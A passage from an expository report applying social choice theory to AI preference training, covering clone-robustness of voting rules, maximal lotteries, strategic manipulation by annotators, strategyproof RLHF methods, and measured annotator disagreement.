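If participants rank every option, a developer could look for near-duplicates in the rankings instead of the text. Checking one pair only requires counting the participants who rank the two options next to each other. But *Identifying Imperfect Clones in Elections* (2025) concludes that finding groups of near-clones, or dividing all the options into such groups, is largely intractable, with efficient algorithms only for special cases.

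### Rules that ignore exact clones

Some voting rules can handle exact clones without weighting or merging them. If no ballot ranks an outside option between two clones, both clones have the same majority margin over that option. Ranked Pairs and Schulze use these margins so that adding a clone does not change whether an outside option wins. Tideman's original version of Ranked Pairs failed his own criterion, independence of clones, but he and Thomas Zavist fixed it in 1989.

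Instant-runoff voting also withstands clones, although it isn't a Condorcet method. It repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers that option's ballots to their next choice. When it eliminates a clone, the ballots go to another clone if one remains. Like plurality, it needs rankings instead of pairwise comparisons.

A Condorcet method can still fail when near-duplicates are added. Copeland's rule, which reward models follow when developers train them on majority labels, fails when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three tie with one win each. Now add a clone of B that everyone ranks just below B. A beats both versions of B, and B beats C and its own clone, so A and B have two wins each, while C still has one and no longer ties for first.

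### Why near-clones are harder

In any large group, someone is likely to rank another option between two near-copies. *Independence of Approximate Clones*, by Théo Delemazure, measures this in two ways:

- $\alpha$ is the share of participants who don't rank the two options next to each other.
- $\beta$ is the average number of options that participants rank between them.

The two measures can differ greatly. If nine of ten participants rank two options next to each other and the tenth ranks one first and the other last out of 100, $\alpha$ is 0.1 but $\beta$ is 9.8.

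Delemazure first applies Tideman's criterion unchanged to near-clones, so removing a winner must make its near-clone win. He proves that no rule can satisfy this strict version for any $\alpha$ above zero if it follows the majority when only two options remain. The proof needs just three options and, with these numbers, 101 ballots:

- Fifty participants rank X, Y, Z.
- Fifty rank Z, Y, X.
- One ranks X, Z, Y.

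Y and Z are next to each other on every ballot, so they are exact clones. X and Y are next to each other on all but the last ballot, so their $\alpha$ is 1/101, or about 1%. Whichever option wins, the criterion leads to a contradiction:

- If X wins, removing it should make its near-clone Y the winner. But Z beats Y by 51 to 50.
- If Y wins, removing it should make its clone Z the winner. But X beats Z by 51 to 50.
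- If Z wins, removing it should make its clone Y the winner. But X beats Y by 51 to 50.

Replacing each fifty with a larger number makes $\alpha$ as small as one likes.

X is the Condorcet winner here, so having a Condorcet winner doesn't guarantee the strict criterion. But the proof relies on majorities of a single vote, and larger majorities do offer protection. If only a share $\alpha$ of participants separates two options, their margins over any third option, measured as shares of participants, differ by at most $2\alpha$. If a Condorcet winner outside the pair beats every other option by more than $2\alpha$, it still wins after either member of the pair is removed. If a Condorcet winner with such margins belongs to the pair and is removed, its near-clone beats every remaining option and wins instead. With $\alpha$ at 5%, a Condorcet winner with at least 56% support against each rival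 is therefore safe under any Condorcet method, but not necessarily under the Borda count.

### A weaker criterion

Delemazure also tries a weaker requirement, that at least one of the two near-clones can be removed without affecting the result. If either near-clone won before the removal, the remaining one must win after it. This rules out cases where each near-clone would win without the other but both lose when they run together. With four or more options, Ranked Pairs, Schulze and instant-runoff voting all still violate this requirement for some ballots, however small $\alpha$ is.

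One of his examples for Ranked Pairs, with 2,026 ballots, has near-clones A and B that only 13 participants separate. The majority margins, in votes, are:

- A over B: 2,006
- B over C: 12
- C over A: 8
- A over D: 4
- D over B: 2
- C and D: tied

Ranked Pairs locks in A over B and B over C, then skips C over A because it would complete a cycle, so A wins. Without B, nothing overrides C's victory over A, so C wins. Without A, D beats B and B beats C, so D wins. Neither near-clone therefore wins unless both are present. The Schulze method picks the same winner as Ranked Pairs in each case.

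When an election has a Condorcet winner, such failures can't happen under any Condorcet method. At most one of the near-clones can be the Condorcet winner, and removing the other doesn't change who wins. For Ranked Pairs and Schulze, Delemazure extends this result to elections where the Smith set has at most three options and no pairwise contest is tied. Studies of real elections suggest that most large elections have a Condorcet winner and that the rest usually have a Smith set of at most three options.

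This guarantee holds for any two options, however different, so we learn little from it about near-duplicates in particular. In effect, it means that one of the two loses and can be removed without harm. Delemazure himself suspects that the weaker requirement is too weak to mean much in practice.

### Elections, skating and mini-juries

To see how often near-clones change real results, Delemazure used three collections of rankings:

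- 1,070 local elections in Scotland, with three to fourteen candidates;
- 48 figure skating contests, each with seven to nine judges;
- 2,581 mini-juries, in which five people ranked four statements that a language model had written to reflect the group's opinions.

None of the Scottish elections had exact clones, but near-clones were common. In 99.4% of the closest pairs, both candidates belonged to the same party. Exact clones appeared in 46% of the skating contests and 36.5% of the mini-juries. Sets of random rankings the same size as the mini-juries would contain them in only 17% of cases.

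He then removed options and checked the results. The table gives the share of pairs that met the strict criterion. Two options count as near-clones here if at least one participant, but no more than 20% of participants, separates them.

| Rule | Exact clones, mini-juries | Near-clones, mini-juries | Near-clones, Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 100% | 85% | 94% |
| Ranked Pairs | 100% | 83% | 94% |
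| Borda | 91% | 71% | 84% |
| Plurality | 91% | 73% | 84% |

Ranked Pairs and instant-runoff voting were 10 to 14 percentage points more stable than Borda for near-clones. They became more reliable as the pairs got closer to exact clones. In the skating data, all four rules passed for every exact or near-clone pair, because most contests had an obvious winner. Delemazure didn't test Schulze but expects it to behave much like Ranked Pairs.

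The mini-juries are the closest of the three to model training, since a language model wrote the options, but each has only five participants. A near-clone there is a pair of options that exactly one participant separates, and one person can reverse a three-to-two majority. This helps explain why Ranked Pairs failed on 17% of these pairs but only 6% of the Scottish ones. Borda's failures may understate the risk in training, because Delemazure removed one option at a time from short lists, whereas a training set can contain dozens of versions of one answer.

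### Exact and near copies in a maximal lottery

Delemazure suggests that randomized rules might avoid his impossibility result if a near-clone could change each option's probability only slightly. Maximal lotteries seem a natural candidate. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), which applies voting rules to comparisons between AI agents, says they guarantee independence of clones.

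This follows from the two-player game that defines the lottery. If two options tie with each other and have identical margins against every other option, choosing one is the same as choosing the other, so a copy gives neither player a new strategy. The original's probability can be split between the two in any proportion without changing any other probability.

That freedom to split is unusual. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) notes that only a vanishingly small part of possible preferences allows more than one maximal lottery. Adding an exact copy of an option creates such a case, but any preference between the copies, however slight, removes it. Halpern and colleagues therefore warn that a near-copy can change the lottery no matter how close it is to the original.

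Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by a margin of 0.2. The maximal lottery assigns each option a probability of one third. Now add A′, which does as well as A against B and C but beats A by 0.01. Each entry below is the margin of the row's option over the column's.

| | A | A′ | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.01 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| A′ | 0.01 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| B | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
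| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

The new lottery gives A′, B and C a probability of one third each, and gives A zero. A's probability would fall from a third to zero even if A′ beat A by only 0.0001.

A and A′ together still have a third of the probability, so the jump is less serious than it looks. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) includes continuity among the conditions that characterize maximal lotteries. As a near-copy's margins approach those of the original, the lottery must therefore approach one that would be valid for an exact copy. If the lottery was unique before the copy was added, the lotteries valid for an exact copy differ only in how A and A′ split their probability, so only that split can jump. If A and A′ are paraphrases, users would see different wording but the same mix of ideas.

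In Nash learning from human feedback, the penalty for moving away from the starting model also smooths the split. At the equilibrium, an answer's probability is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi)/\tau}$$

where $P(y\succ\pi)$ is the answer's win rate against the trained model and $\tau$ is the weight on the penalty. In the example, if A and A′ together have a third of the probability, the win rate of A′ is only about 0.17 percentage points higher. If the two start out equally likely and $\tau$ is 0.01, A′ ends up with about 54% of their combined probability instead of all of it.

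### Robust lotteries

Maximal lotteries can also change sharply when the mix of participants shifts. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which English and Spanish speakers compare three AI models. In both groups, model 1 beats model 2 and model 2 beats model 3. But model 1 beats model 3 among English speakers, while model 3 beats model 1 among Spanish speakers. Every margin within each group is 0.6. If 51% of participants speak English, model 1 is the Condorcet winner and the lottery selects it with 100% probability. At 49%, the pooled preferences form a cycle, and the lottery selects models 1 and 3 with a probability of about 49.5% each.

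A robust lottery instead maximizes the worst result across a range of possible populations. Let $M^{(k)}$ be the matrix of margins in group $k$ and $w_k$ the group's share of the population. The lottery $p$ then maximizes

$$\min_{w\in W}\;\min_q\; p^{\top}\Big(\sum_k w_k M^{(k)}\Big)q$$

where $W$ contains every mix of groups within a chosen distance of the observed one, and $q$ is any rival lottery. If $W$ contains only the observed mix, this is the ordinary maximal lottery.

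If $W$ contains every possible mix in the language example, the robust lottery picks model 1 with probability 2/3 and model 2 with probability 1/3. It wins at least 40% of the time in both groups against any rival. Model 1 alone would win only 20% of the time against model 3 among Spanish speakers.

Khalaf and colleagues found a similar benefit in votes from LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots. They grouped the votes by prompt language. The ordinary lottery put most of its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust versions spread it over several strong models. On votes held back for testing, the robust versions had a higher win rate in the worst-served groups and a modestly lower one in the best-served groups.

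They also prove that adding versions of an option doesn't change the lottery's probabilities for the other options, provided the versions do no better than the original against any opponent in any population under consideration. The original and its versions then share the probability the original had alone. The guarantee assumes that no other lottery was equally good before the versions were added. Ordinary maximal lotteries are a special case, so it covers them too.

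On the five ballots, green is such a version of red, so a maximal lottery would still pick blue if there were a hundred greens. The theorem doesn't cover A′, which is slightly better than A, and the experiments on real votes didn't test the effect of adding copies.

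## What can people gain by ranking or proposing options strategically?

Duplicate options can change a Borda result without anyone intending it. People can also change it on purpose, by misreporting their preferences or by choosing which options everyone else has to rank. Borda said that his method was "intended for only honest men" (quoted in Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024, *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*).

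### Burying a rival

On the five ballots, red wins with 7 points against 6 for blue and 2 for green. The three participants who rank blue first can't give it any more points, but they can take points away from red. If two of them move red below green, a tactic called burial, blue wins with 6 points against 5 for red and 4 for green.

The result depends on how many blue supporters bury red. If only one does, blue and red tie at 6 points. If all three do, blue still wins, but green is only one point behind. The two red supporters prefer green to blue, so they could respond by ranking green first. Green, the blue supporters' least favorite option, would then win by 7 points to 6.

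Burial is even simpler in pairwise training data. A blue supporter who prefers red to green picks green when comparing the two, and answers every comparison involving blue honestly.

### When everyone does it

Suppose three camps of equal size sincerely rank four options as follows:

- A, B, C, D
- B, C, A, D
- C, A, B, D

Everyone puts D last. Under Borda, A, B and C tie with an average of 2 points per ballot, and D gets no points. Each camp can break the tie by lifting D to second place, which pushes both rivals to its favourite down one place. The table shows the average points per ballot as more camps do this.

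| Camps that lift D | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A's camp | 2 | 5/3 | 5/3 | 2/3 |
| A's and B's camps | 5/3 | 5/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| All three | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 2 |

A camp that does this alone gets its favourite elected. If all three do it, D wins, although nobody sincerely prefers D to any other option. If two camps do it, the third would do better to rank honestly, but it can't know that without knowing what the other two have done.

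A Condorcet method would also elect D from the last set of ballots, since D now beats every other option by two camps to one. The difference from Borda is that if only one camp lifted D, it would gain nothing under Copeland, Ranked Pairs, Schulze or a maximal lottery, because lifting D doesn't affect the contests between A, B and C.

### No reasonable rule is immune

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, applies to any rule that picks a single winner from rankings. If at least three options can win, either one participant always gets their way, or in some cases a participant can get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking. With only two options, majority voting avoids this problem, because misreporting can only help the option a participant likes less.

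The theorem covers Condorcet methods too, and Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, gives an example of burial that works under both Borda and minimax. Minimax is a Condorcet method that picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. Call the candidates P, Q and Z:

- 49% of voters rank P, Q, Z.
- 24% rank Q, P, Z.
- 24% rank Q, Z, P.
- 3% rank Z, Q, P.

Q is the Condorcet winner, beating P by 51 to 49 and Z by 97 to 3. If P's supporters all rank Z above Q, Z beats Q by 52 to 48, P beats Z by 73 to 27, and Q still beats P by 51 to 49. This creates a cycle in which P has the narrowest defeat, so minimax, Ranked Pairs and Schulze all elect P.

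P's supporters gain much less under a maximal lottery. On the insincere ballots, it still picks Q with a probability of about 88%, while P, their favourite, gets 8% and Z, their last choice, gets 4%. But randomizing doesn't remove the problem in general. Gibbard later showed that if no participant can ever gain by lying under a randomized rule, the rule must be a mixture of rules that each either depend on only one participant's ballot or only ever choose between the same two options.

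### How often manipulation works

One way to compare rules is by how strong a majority has to be before no coalition can overturn it. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) uses a model in which a share $\theta$ of participants have the same ranking and everyone else's ranking is random. The coalition consists of people who prefer some other option to the winner, and it knows how everyone else will vote. In a large group, manipulation almost always succeeds when $\theta$ is below a certain threshold and almost always fails above it.

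For Borda, the threshold takes only a few lines to derive. Let option 1 be first in the shared ranking and option 2 second. Half of the remaining participants prefer option 2, and they rank it first and option 1 last, which gives option 2 a lead of $m-1$ points on each of their ballots. On the ballots of the other half, option 1 leads by $(m+1)/3$ points on average. It also leads by one point on each ballot with the shared ranking. Option 2 therefore overtakes option 1 when

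$$\frac{1-\theta}{2}\left[(m-1)-\frac{m+1}{3}\right] > \theta, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \theta < \frac{m-2}{m+1}$$

The same coalition has a harder task under a Condorcet method. Its members already rank option 2 above option 1, so they can't change the result of that contest. They have to make option 1 lose to a third option instead.

| Rule | Threshold, 5 options | Threshold, 10 options |
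|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 0% | 0% |
| Ranked Pairs, Schulze | 14% | 14% |
| Copeland | 25% | 25% |
| Plurality | 23% | 29% |
| Borda | 50% | 73% |

The model is crude, but it predicts the order of the rules by vulnerability to manipulation well. Durand checked it against Netflix film ratings and ballots from political elections, counting how often a coalition could have changed the result. For five options, the predicted order closely matched the actual one in both datasets, apart from two rules not shown here. In the Netflix data, Borda became more vulnerable relative to the Condorcet methods as the number of options grew. Successful manipulations also aren't very hard to find. *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* (2010) found that simple algorithms often find the best one for a coalition.

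Borda does much better on the measure that Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) use in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, which is how many extra copies of an honest ballot a participant would need to do at least as well as with their best lie. With $m$ options, the worst case for Borda is $m-2$ copies, however many people vote. For any Condorcet method, the worst case is at least $(n-1)/2$ copies with $n$ participants. With four options and 1,001 participants, a participant therefore needs at most two extra honest ballots to match their best lie under Borda, but can need 500 or more under a Condorcet method. They also prove that no rule that treats participants equally and lets every option win can guarantee less than $m-2$ for groups of every size.

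On the five ballots, a single blue supporter who buries red helps blue as much as if they had cast a second honest ballot. Burying red produces a 6–6 tie, and the extra honest ballot would produce an 8–8 tie.

These findings are compatible because Durand counts how often a coalition can succeed, while Berker and colleagues measure how much one person's lie can achieve in the worst case, however rare. Borda's advantage also depends on having many more participants than options. With five annotators and a hundred sampled answers, one lie can be worth 98 honest ballots under Borda, but at most four under a Condorcet method.

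### How much a manipulator has to know

A voter who wants to manipulate the result needs some idea of how others will vote. *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information* (2011) considers lies that, given what the voter knows, sometimes help and never hurt. A voter who knows nothing about the other ballots has no such lie under Borda or any Condorcet method. For instance, ranking red below its true place could elect green, which the voter likes even less.

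A little information changes this, especially for Borda. Holliday and colleagues trained over 100,000 small neural networks to vote on behalf of one participant in groups of 5 to 21, with three to six options. Each network received that participant's utilities and one kind of partial information, such as how many participants ranked each option first or which option wins each head-to-head contest. The researchers measured the participant's average gain over honest voting.

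A manipulator who knew only which candidates beat which others head-to-head could manipulate Borda very profitably. Minimax and a related Condorcet method, Split Cycle, were the most resistant overall. In tests that placed voters and candidates at random on a two-dimensional map of opinions, even the best networks couldn't profit against either method. Instant-runoff was quite vulnerable to a manipulator with full information, but much less so to the networks.

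Annotators don't see poll results, but they may be able to use the current model. If it tends to give red answers, a blue supporter can guess that red is the main rival and rank it lower than they sincerely would.

### Lying to a reward model

Honesty is best in a vote between two options, but an annotator choosing between two answers can have an incentive to lie because the comparisons are pooled. A choice between red and green also affects whether red outscores blue. Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out this consequence of the Borda theorem in 2023.

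*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that instead estimate a separate reward for each participant and then combine them. In its model, a participant's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features. Each of $k$ participants judges $n$ fixed pairs of answers, and a strategic participant judges them as if they had different weights. A method is strategyproof if no participant can do better by judging dishonestly, whatever the others do.

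They show that two existing methods fail this test. One, Pessimistic Social Welfare, picks the answer with the highest estimated total reward. Suppose the first participant's weights are (1, 0) and the second's are (0, 1). Answer $a$ has features (0.5, 0.5) and answer $b$ has (0.75, 0). Honest reports give $a$ a total of 1 and $b$ a total of 0.75, so the method picks $a$, which is worth 0.5 to the first participant. If that participant claims to have weights (1, −1), the total for $a$ falls to 0.5 while the total for $b$ stays at 0.75, so the method picks $b$, which is worth 0.75 to them. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the reward of the worst-off participant.

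A single dishonest participant can do far more damage than this. Suppose there are ten participants and two answers, $a$ and $b$. Nine participants mildly like a feature that only $a$ has, so $a$ is worth about 1 to the group in total. The tenth gets nothing from $a$ and 0.01 from $b$. $b$ also has a lot of another feature, which nobody cares about. The tenth participant pretends to care about that feature as strongly as the model allows, which makes $b$ look very slightly better than $a$. Pessimistic Social Welfare then picks $b$, and the group's total falls from about 1 to 0.01.

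The lie works because the method estimates how strongly people feel. In the Bradley–Terry model, someone with a strong preference chooses more consistently, so the liar only has to favour the third feature every time. The lie also requires the other nine people's preferences to be weak enough to add up to no more than one person's maximum. If each of them felt as strongly as the liar pretends to, $a$ would keep a large lead. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this worst case only for Pessimistic Social Welfare.

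### What honesty costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with $k$ participants, any strategyproof method achieves only $1/k$ of the best possible average reward in the worst case. The proof turns each set of rankings into a training problem, so that a strategyproof training method would give a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic method must then follow one participant. Suppose that participant slightly prefers $a$ to $b$, while everyone else values $b$ highly and gets nothing from $a$. The method picks $a$, for a total value of 1, although $b$ would have given a total of nearly $k$.

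Their own proposal gets around this limit by adding an assumption and accepting approximate honesty. It has three steps:

1. Estimate each participant's weights, along with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across participants.
3. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable weights within the margins of error.

The median limits what exaggeration can achieve. If three participants give humour weights of −2, −1 and 3, the median is −1. If the third claimed 300 instead, the median would still be −1, but the average would rise from 0 to 99.

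The added assumption is that training can adjust each feature independently, within fixed limits. Then only the sign of each median matters, and participants who could report their weights directly would have no reason to lie. Answers in ordinary language don't fit this assumption well. For example, more detail usually means more length, so someone who dislikes length might gain by misreporting how much they value detail.

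Because the method has to estimate weights from noisy choices, some incentive to lie remains. With $d$ features, participant $i$ can gain at most about

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{d/n}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms, where $\kappa_i$ is smaller when the pairs they judged cover the possible behaviours well. If everyone is honest, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about

$$\sqrt{d/k}+\kappa^* k\sqrt{d/n}$$

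where $\kappa^*$ depends on how well the data cover the best model's behaviour. The second term grows with the number of participants. To keep it constant when that number doubles, each person has to judge four times as many pairs, which means eight times as many judgments in total.

The first term is the loss from using a median instead of an average, and it is supposed to shrink to zero as more people take part. The proof assumes that the median and average converge whenever extreme weights are rare, but this fails for lopsided populations. If 60% of people give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 2, the average is 0.2 and the median is −1, no matter how many people take part. The median then reflects only the majority's preference, even though the minority cares more. The same thing happened in the reward model to students who needed information about the Pell Grant.

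### Honest answers through randomness

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that ordinary pooled training can also be strategyproof in one idealized setting. They too assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features. In this setting, the finished model faces the same pairs of answers as the annotators did and picks each answer as often as the fitted Bradley–Terry model predicts. On average, everyone then fares the same as if the model copied a randomly drawn annotator's choice on each pair. If annotators' choices contain no noise, lying can't help them, because a false choice makes a difference only when the model copies it, and the model then picks the answer the liar likes less.

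The five ballots show how this can be consistent with the burial example. If we draw a random pair of colours and let a random participant choose between them, red wins with probability 7/15, blue with 6/15 and green with 2/15, in proportion to their Borda points. A blue supporter who prefers red to green but ranks green above red moves 1/15 from red to green without changing blue's chances, so they end up worse off. Burial helps only when the option with the most points is chosen always or almost always. Reinforcement learning with a weak penalty comes close to this, so it brings the incentive back.

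Noise also gives annotators a reason to exaggerate. Someone who would honestly pick their preferred answer 70% of the time gains by picking it every time.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when a few people care a great deal and most people mildly disagree with them, the best achievable total utility can be any number of times higher than what the random approach delivers. They found only limited losses of utility in real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language models' answers, where such extreme patterns didn't arise.

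### Paying for the truth

Developers could also give people an incentive to report honestly, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes several ways to do so. One family of methods charges each party for the harm its report does to the others. Another, peer prediction, pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's, which is useful when there is no correct answer to check against. The simplest version rewards agreement, so it could push people with unusual but sincere views to hide them.

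*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes a platform that updates the weight of each worker's feedback over time. These updates are meant to give honest workers more influence or pay than they could get by misreporting.

Anonymous users are harder to deal with because, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes, developers can't give them contracts, performance tests or questions with known answers. The paper instead uses differences in quality between models to judge how much weight to give a user's choices. This should help against careless clicking, but it seems less useful against someone with an agenda, who can choose sensibly on every topic except the one they want to influence.

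Honest reporting doesn't always require payment. *The Alignment Game* (2025) proves that it is optimal for two parties in a model of repeated curation, where each round of selection shapes the next. That result doesn't apply to a large pool of annotators whose choices train one reward model.

### Proposing options instead of misreporting

Someone who can add options may not need to misreport their ranking to change the result. Green-Armytage calls it strategic entry when a candidate who can't win joins a race to change who does. In his simulations, Borda gave candidates this incentive more often than any of the seven other rules he tested. Plurality gave losing candidates a reason to withdraw more often than the other rules did, because of vote splitting.

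Green could be such an entrant on the five ballots. If the two red supporters propose it, red wins even though everyone ranks honestly. They would need additional weak versions of red to overcome a larger majority for blue.

Blue's supporters can respond by burying red below green, with the risks already described, or by proposing a weak version of blue. If they add navy, which everyone ranks directly below blue, the totals become blue 11, red 9, navy 6 and green 4, and blue wins again. If both sides add the same number of weak versions, the larger side wins, so the advantage goes to whichever group is better at submitting proposals.

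An added option can help one it doesn't resemble. In the counterexample from Procaccia and colleagues, copying option c made b win. Supporters of b could therefore submit more versions of c, and a search for near-copies of the winner wouldn't find them.

Under a Condorcet method, adding weak versions of an option can't by itself stop a Condorcet winner from winning, but a group could still propose a decoy and rank it insincerely to create a cycle.

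### Who has a reason to try

The theorems and simulations show what a strategic participant could achieve. None of these works measures how often annotators label strategically, and many labels that look insincere have a more ordinary explanation. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often have no settled opinion on the questions they are asked. For 18.6% of prompts in two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. Such a filter wouldn't remove a careful manipulator, whose answers would probably be very consistent, and could even increase that person's share of the remaining data.

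Paid annotators usually have little reason to manipulate the outcome. They may never use the finished model, each contributes a small part of the data, and a developer who checks how often they agree with others may drop them for unusual answers. They have a more obvious motive to save effort. Annotators have more reason to manipulate if they hold strong political or moral views, or if the pool is small enough that one person can decide a close result.

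Users care more about what the model does. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists users, annotators and people hired to test the model for weaknesses among those who may want to steer it. But one user among millions has almost no effect, so working out how to misreport preferences is hardly worth the effort. Submitting more feedback or recruiting people who agree is an easier way to gain influence.

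Interest groups have the clearest motive to rank or propose options strategically. A company, party or campaign may care about how a model answers a handful of questions, and it can tell its members which option to rank lower than they really would. Such a group is much more like the coalitions in Durand's study than like a lone voter. A public consultation on a model's principles could give it its best opportunity, particularly if members can submit statements as well as vote on them.

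## How far can the result stray from what people want when they disagree?

A training procedure produces one ordering of the answers whether its annotators nearly agree or are evenly divided. How badly that ordering serves them depends on how many of them disagree with it and how much each one minds. Comparisons are reasonably good evidence of how many disagree but poor evidence of how much they mind.

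### Measuring agreement across a panel

Kendall's coefficient of concordance, written $W$, is a standard measure of agreement among people who rank the same options. Suppose $n$ participants rank $m$ options, and let $R_j$ be the sum of the places they give option $j$. These sums average $n(m+1)/2$. $W$ compares their spread around that average with the largest spread possible:

$$W = \frac{12\sum_j \big(R_j - n(m+1)/2\big)^2}{n^2(m^3-m)}$$

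$W$ is 1 when all ballots are identical and 0 when every option has the same sum of places. On the five ballots, the sums are 8 for red, 9 for blue and 13 for green, and their average is 10. The squared deviations from that average add up to 14, so $W$ is 168/600, or 0.28. An option's sum of places is a constant minus its Borda total, so $W$ also measures how far apart the Borda totals are.

The agreement index starts from pairs. Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*, define it as the average size of the majority margin over all pairs:

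$$A = \frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}}\sum_{\{x,y\}} |2p_{xy}-1|$$

where $p_{xy}$ is the share of participants who prefer $x$ to $y$. Two of the three pairs of colours split 60:40 and contribute 0.2 each. Everyone prefers red to green, so that pair contributes 1, and the index is 1.4/3, or about 0.47.

Small panels can score well on both measures by chance. If five people ranked the colours at random, $W$ would average 0.2 and the index 0.375, so the five ballots agree only slightly more than random ones would. Both of these averages fall towards zero as the panel grows.

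The measures can also give different results. In an even majority cycle of three ballots, every option's places have the same sum, so $W$ is 0, but every pair splits two to one, so the index is 1/3. With two options, $W$ is the square of the index, so a 60:40 split scores 0.2 on the index and 0.04 on $W$.

Both measures use only pairwise shares. Ouaguenouni and colleagues compare a population in which all six rankings of a, b and c are equally common with one in which half the people rank a, b, c and the other half c, b, a. Every pair splits evenly in each population, so both measures are zero for each, although the second consists of two opposed camps. A panel-wide average can also hide strong agreement. In another of their examples, 95% of participants put the same option last out of fifteen, but the index is only 0.12 because the other fourteen are in random order. Measures of disagreement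 about a single option, which the next section covers, can distinguish such cases.

### How often annotators disagree, and why

Most preference datasets contain only one label per pair, so disagreement between annotators can't be measured. For *Diverging Preferences* (2024, published at ICML in 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind two datasets that had been public only in aggregated form. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each answer in about 12,000 pairs on a scale of 1 to 5.

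Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, meaning that they disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator thought the first answer was significantly better and at least one thought the second was. Cohen's kappa, weighted to penalize large differences more, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The public release of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with the most disagreement, so measuring agreement on that release would have overestimated it.

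The share of pairs on which annotators diverge depends heavily on how many people judge each pair, so a 39% rate doesn't mean the population is close to evenly split on 39% of pairs. If every annotator had a 90% chance of choosing the same answer, four annotators would still fail to be unanimous 34% of the time. The kappas suggest more disagreement than in this example.

To find the causes, the researchers read a sample of diverging pairs and sorted them into ten categories, which can overlap. These were the most common in HelpSteer2, with complexity added for comparison:

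| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |

One typical request asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer took 356 words and the other 53, and more careful annotation wouldn't settle which is right. Refusals caused many disagreements in MultiPref too, including 20% over which of two refusals was better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects what individuals like, and that treating it as noise is a mistake. They base this on their own reading of the answers, since they didn't ask annotators for their reasons. The researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, with kappas just under 0.6.

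The researchers then trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 new pairs. For the model trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 scores, the average gap between its scores for the two answers was 1.57 where annotators agreed on the better answer and 0.86 where most called it a tie. It was 1.22 where they disagreed and 1.34 where they disagreed strongly, so the gap was almost as large for contested pairs as for agreed ones. Some gap would appear even if the scores were partly random, because the researchers always subtracted the lower score from the higher, but that also applies to ties.

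Aggregating the labels partly explains this, because it makes a three-to-one vote look the same as a four-to-nothing vote. Yet the pattern persisted in models trained on each annotator's label separately. Models that predict a range of scores for each answer were better at separating contested pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

### What a thin margin turns into

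Suppose 52% of a population prefers answer A to answer B. With $n$ randomly chosen judgments, the usual 95% margin of error is about $0.98/\sqrt{n}$. Reducing it to two percentage points, the gap between 52% and a tie, takes $(0.98/0.02)^2$, or about 2,400 judgments on that one pair. Even then, the chance of ruling out a tie is only about 50%, and raising it to 80% takes about 4,900 judgments.

Four annotators can't reliably show which option a narrow majority prefers. If 52% of people prefer A to B and 48% prefer B, most of the four would favour A 34% of the time and B 28% of the time, and they would tie the rest of the time. A reward model can pool judgments across similar prompts, but this helps only if people's preferences are also similar across those prompts.

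Now suppose the developer has estimated the split perfectly. With just these two answers, the Bradley–Terry model puts A ahead by $\log(52/48)$, or about 0.08. The policy formula multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{\beta \times 0.08}$, which equals $(52/48)^\beta$. If the starting model writes both equally often, the result is:

| $\beta$ | Odds of A over B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 52% |
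| 10 | 2.2 | 69% |
| 50 | 55 | 98% |

At $\beta = 1$, the trained model reproduces the population's split. At $\beta = 50$, it almost never produces B, although 48% of the population prefers B. Halpern and colleagues call this narrowing of a model's behaviour "preference collapse".

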